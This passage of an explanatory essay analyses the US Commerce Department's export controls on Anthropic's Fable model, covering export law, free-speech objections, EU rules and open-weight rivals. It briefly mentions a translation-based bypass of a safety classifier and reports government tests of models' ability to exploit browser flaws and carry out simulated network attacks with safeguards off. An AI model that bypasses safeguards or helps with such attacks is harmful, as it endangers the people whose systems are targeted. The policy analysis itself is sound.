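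The letter cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about those agencies, but says using the rule to restrict every foreign person was unprecedented. The customer that sued, Legion LegalTech, had employees in Canada.

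It is also doubtful that Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner asks Fable a question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the difficulty, which runs roughly like this:

1. A company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has, in law, exported it to that person's country.
2. A release has to reveal the technology itself. The department explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to it is not enough.
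3. A Fable user sends a request and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code.
4. So the user has received a service, and the department has traditionally left cloud services outside these controls.

The department could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, by training its own model on the first model's answers. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This is a good answer, although distillation may be much easier than recovering source code.

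Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested instead that each answer might itself count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop something on the control list. That would avoid the problem of release, since a user plainly receives the answer. It would also focus on dangerous content and leave most uses of the model alone. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled items that their answers would help anyone make.

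Three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department doesn't already have that authority. The bill is some evidence of that but not proof, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to settle a dispute about whether it exists.

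Legion LegalTech asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. A week later the department lifted the controls, which made the lawsuit largely moot. New encryption rules had done the same to the lawsuits of the 1990s.

### The free-speech objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that fought the encryption controls in court, argued that the order threatened free expression. EFF cited the principle from *Bernstein* and related cases that code is speech, and said that people need access to software tools to express themselves. It also objected that the government had restricted Anthropic's models without clear standards while leaving similar models alone. EFF mistakenly calls the order an executive order, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

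The encryption cases fit Fable imperfectly. The Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and Fable's users never see its source code. The cases would fit more closely if the government stopped Anthropic from publishing a model's weights, although people can't read billions of numbers as they read a program. For a hosted model, the more natural argument is that the order blocked the answers, which are mostly ordinary text. Legion LegalTech made the related argument that Fable and its answers are informational materials. Congress has protected such materials from presidential sanctions, but the 2018 export act has no equivalent protection.

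EFF's argument about procedure is stronger. Like the licensing scheme the Ninth Circuit panel rejected in *Bernstein*, the letter to Anthropic relied on vague grounds. It gave no specific reason, and nobody outside the government knew what the company had to do to satisfy it. A court might still uphold the order, because judges usually defer to the president on national security and the government could say it was restricting a hacking tool for reasons unrelated to any ideas. EFF accepts that the risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited regulation.

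### A legal power to block releases

The June 2 executive order set up a voluntary system in which developers could submit models for government cybersecurity testing 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement on Anthropic. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the decision showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

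Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create that power through a process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had endorsed mandatory testing before release, comparing it to the approval of medicines. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models.

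Such a law could make an order like this one more predictable and easier to defend. It could require officials to state what harm they fear, decide by a deadline and explain the decision to a judge. It could also require them to check whether other models already offer the same ability, as the Commerce Department had to do for ordinary dual-use goods during the Cold War. With that requirement, the two sides would have had to test their competing claims about weaker models before hundreds of millions of people lost access.

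People would still disagree about the threshold. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that a bill Anthropic put forward in October also counted $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass was far below that level. Officials could reply that a regulator has to estimate what a model might do next, and that waiting for proof of a catastrophe would make the power useless. Large developers may also find compulsory testing easier to afford than new competitors would, so their support for it may be partly self-interested.

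Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks, test their models against attack and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. The act also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which gives the EU a legal route to the result the US government reached through an export letter.

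The EU's rules require developers to manage the risk but largely let them choose the safeguards. A developer that found a bypass through translation could improve its classifier and keep the model's ability to translate. Many companies had already written similar policies for themselves, though a company can rewrite its own policy when it becomes inconvenient. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve such companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

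### A hosted model and its downloadable rivals

Anthropic withdrew Fable within hours, which nobody could have done with PGP. The order was therefore far more effective than the encryption controls at stopping people from using a particular product, but it couldn't stop them from using similar ones.

The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised a model as having frontier capability without the risk of export controls, much as satellite makers once advertised products as "ITAR-free". Graylin and Rosenwasser call both moves responses to the US action. Sakana's advertising probably was, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to train, so Z.ai must have been preparing its release before the order.

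They also report data from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth can't be a response to a single order in June. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, so their behavior is a poor guide to what a hospital or bank would do if it had built its systems around one model.

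For the most dangerous abilities, substitutes were much worse. British and American government testers examined the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July, and Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, summarise the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent browser-engine flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
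| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them than the testers did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. In the WIRED story *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, Schneier predicted in June that other models would match Mythos and Fable within months, with open-source models taking slightly longer. In the July results, open-weight models had not yet caught up on the hardest tasks.

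Restricting those hardest tasks could therefore have delayed some attackers, at least for a few months, but restricting the ability to find simple flaws would have delayed almost nobody. The order covered both, along with everything else Fable could do, such as translating letters and summarising contracts.

The order also did harm that may last longer than the controls did. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, and they recommend keeping open-weight models as a backup. Graylin and Rosenwasser claim that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the leading laboratories' engineers out of their own models. This is exaggerated because their figure of up to 70% counts everyone born abroad, while the order exempted citizens and permanent residents. But their broader worry about trust is reasonable.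 A foreign hospital that relied on Fable now knows that it could lose the model on a Friday evening because of a report it isn't allowed to read.
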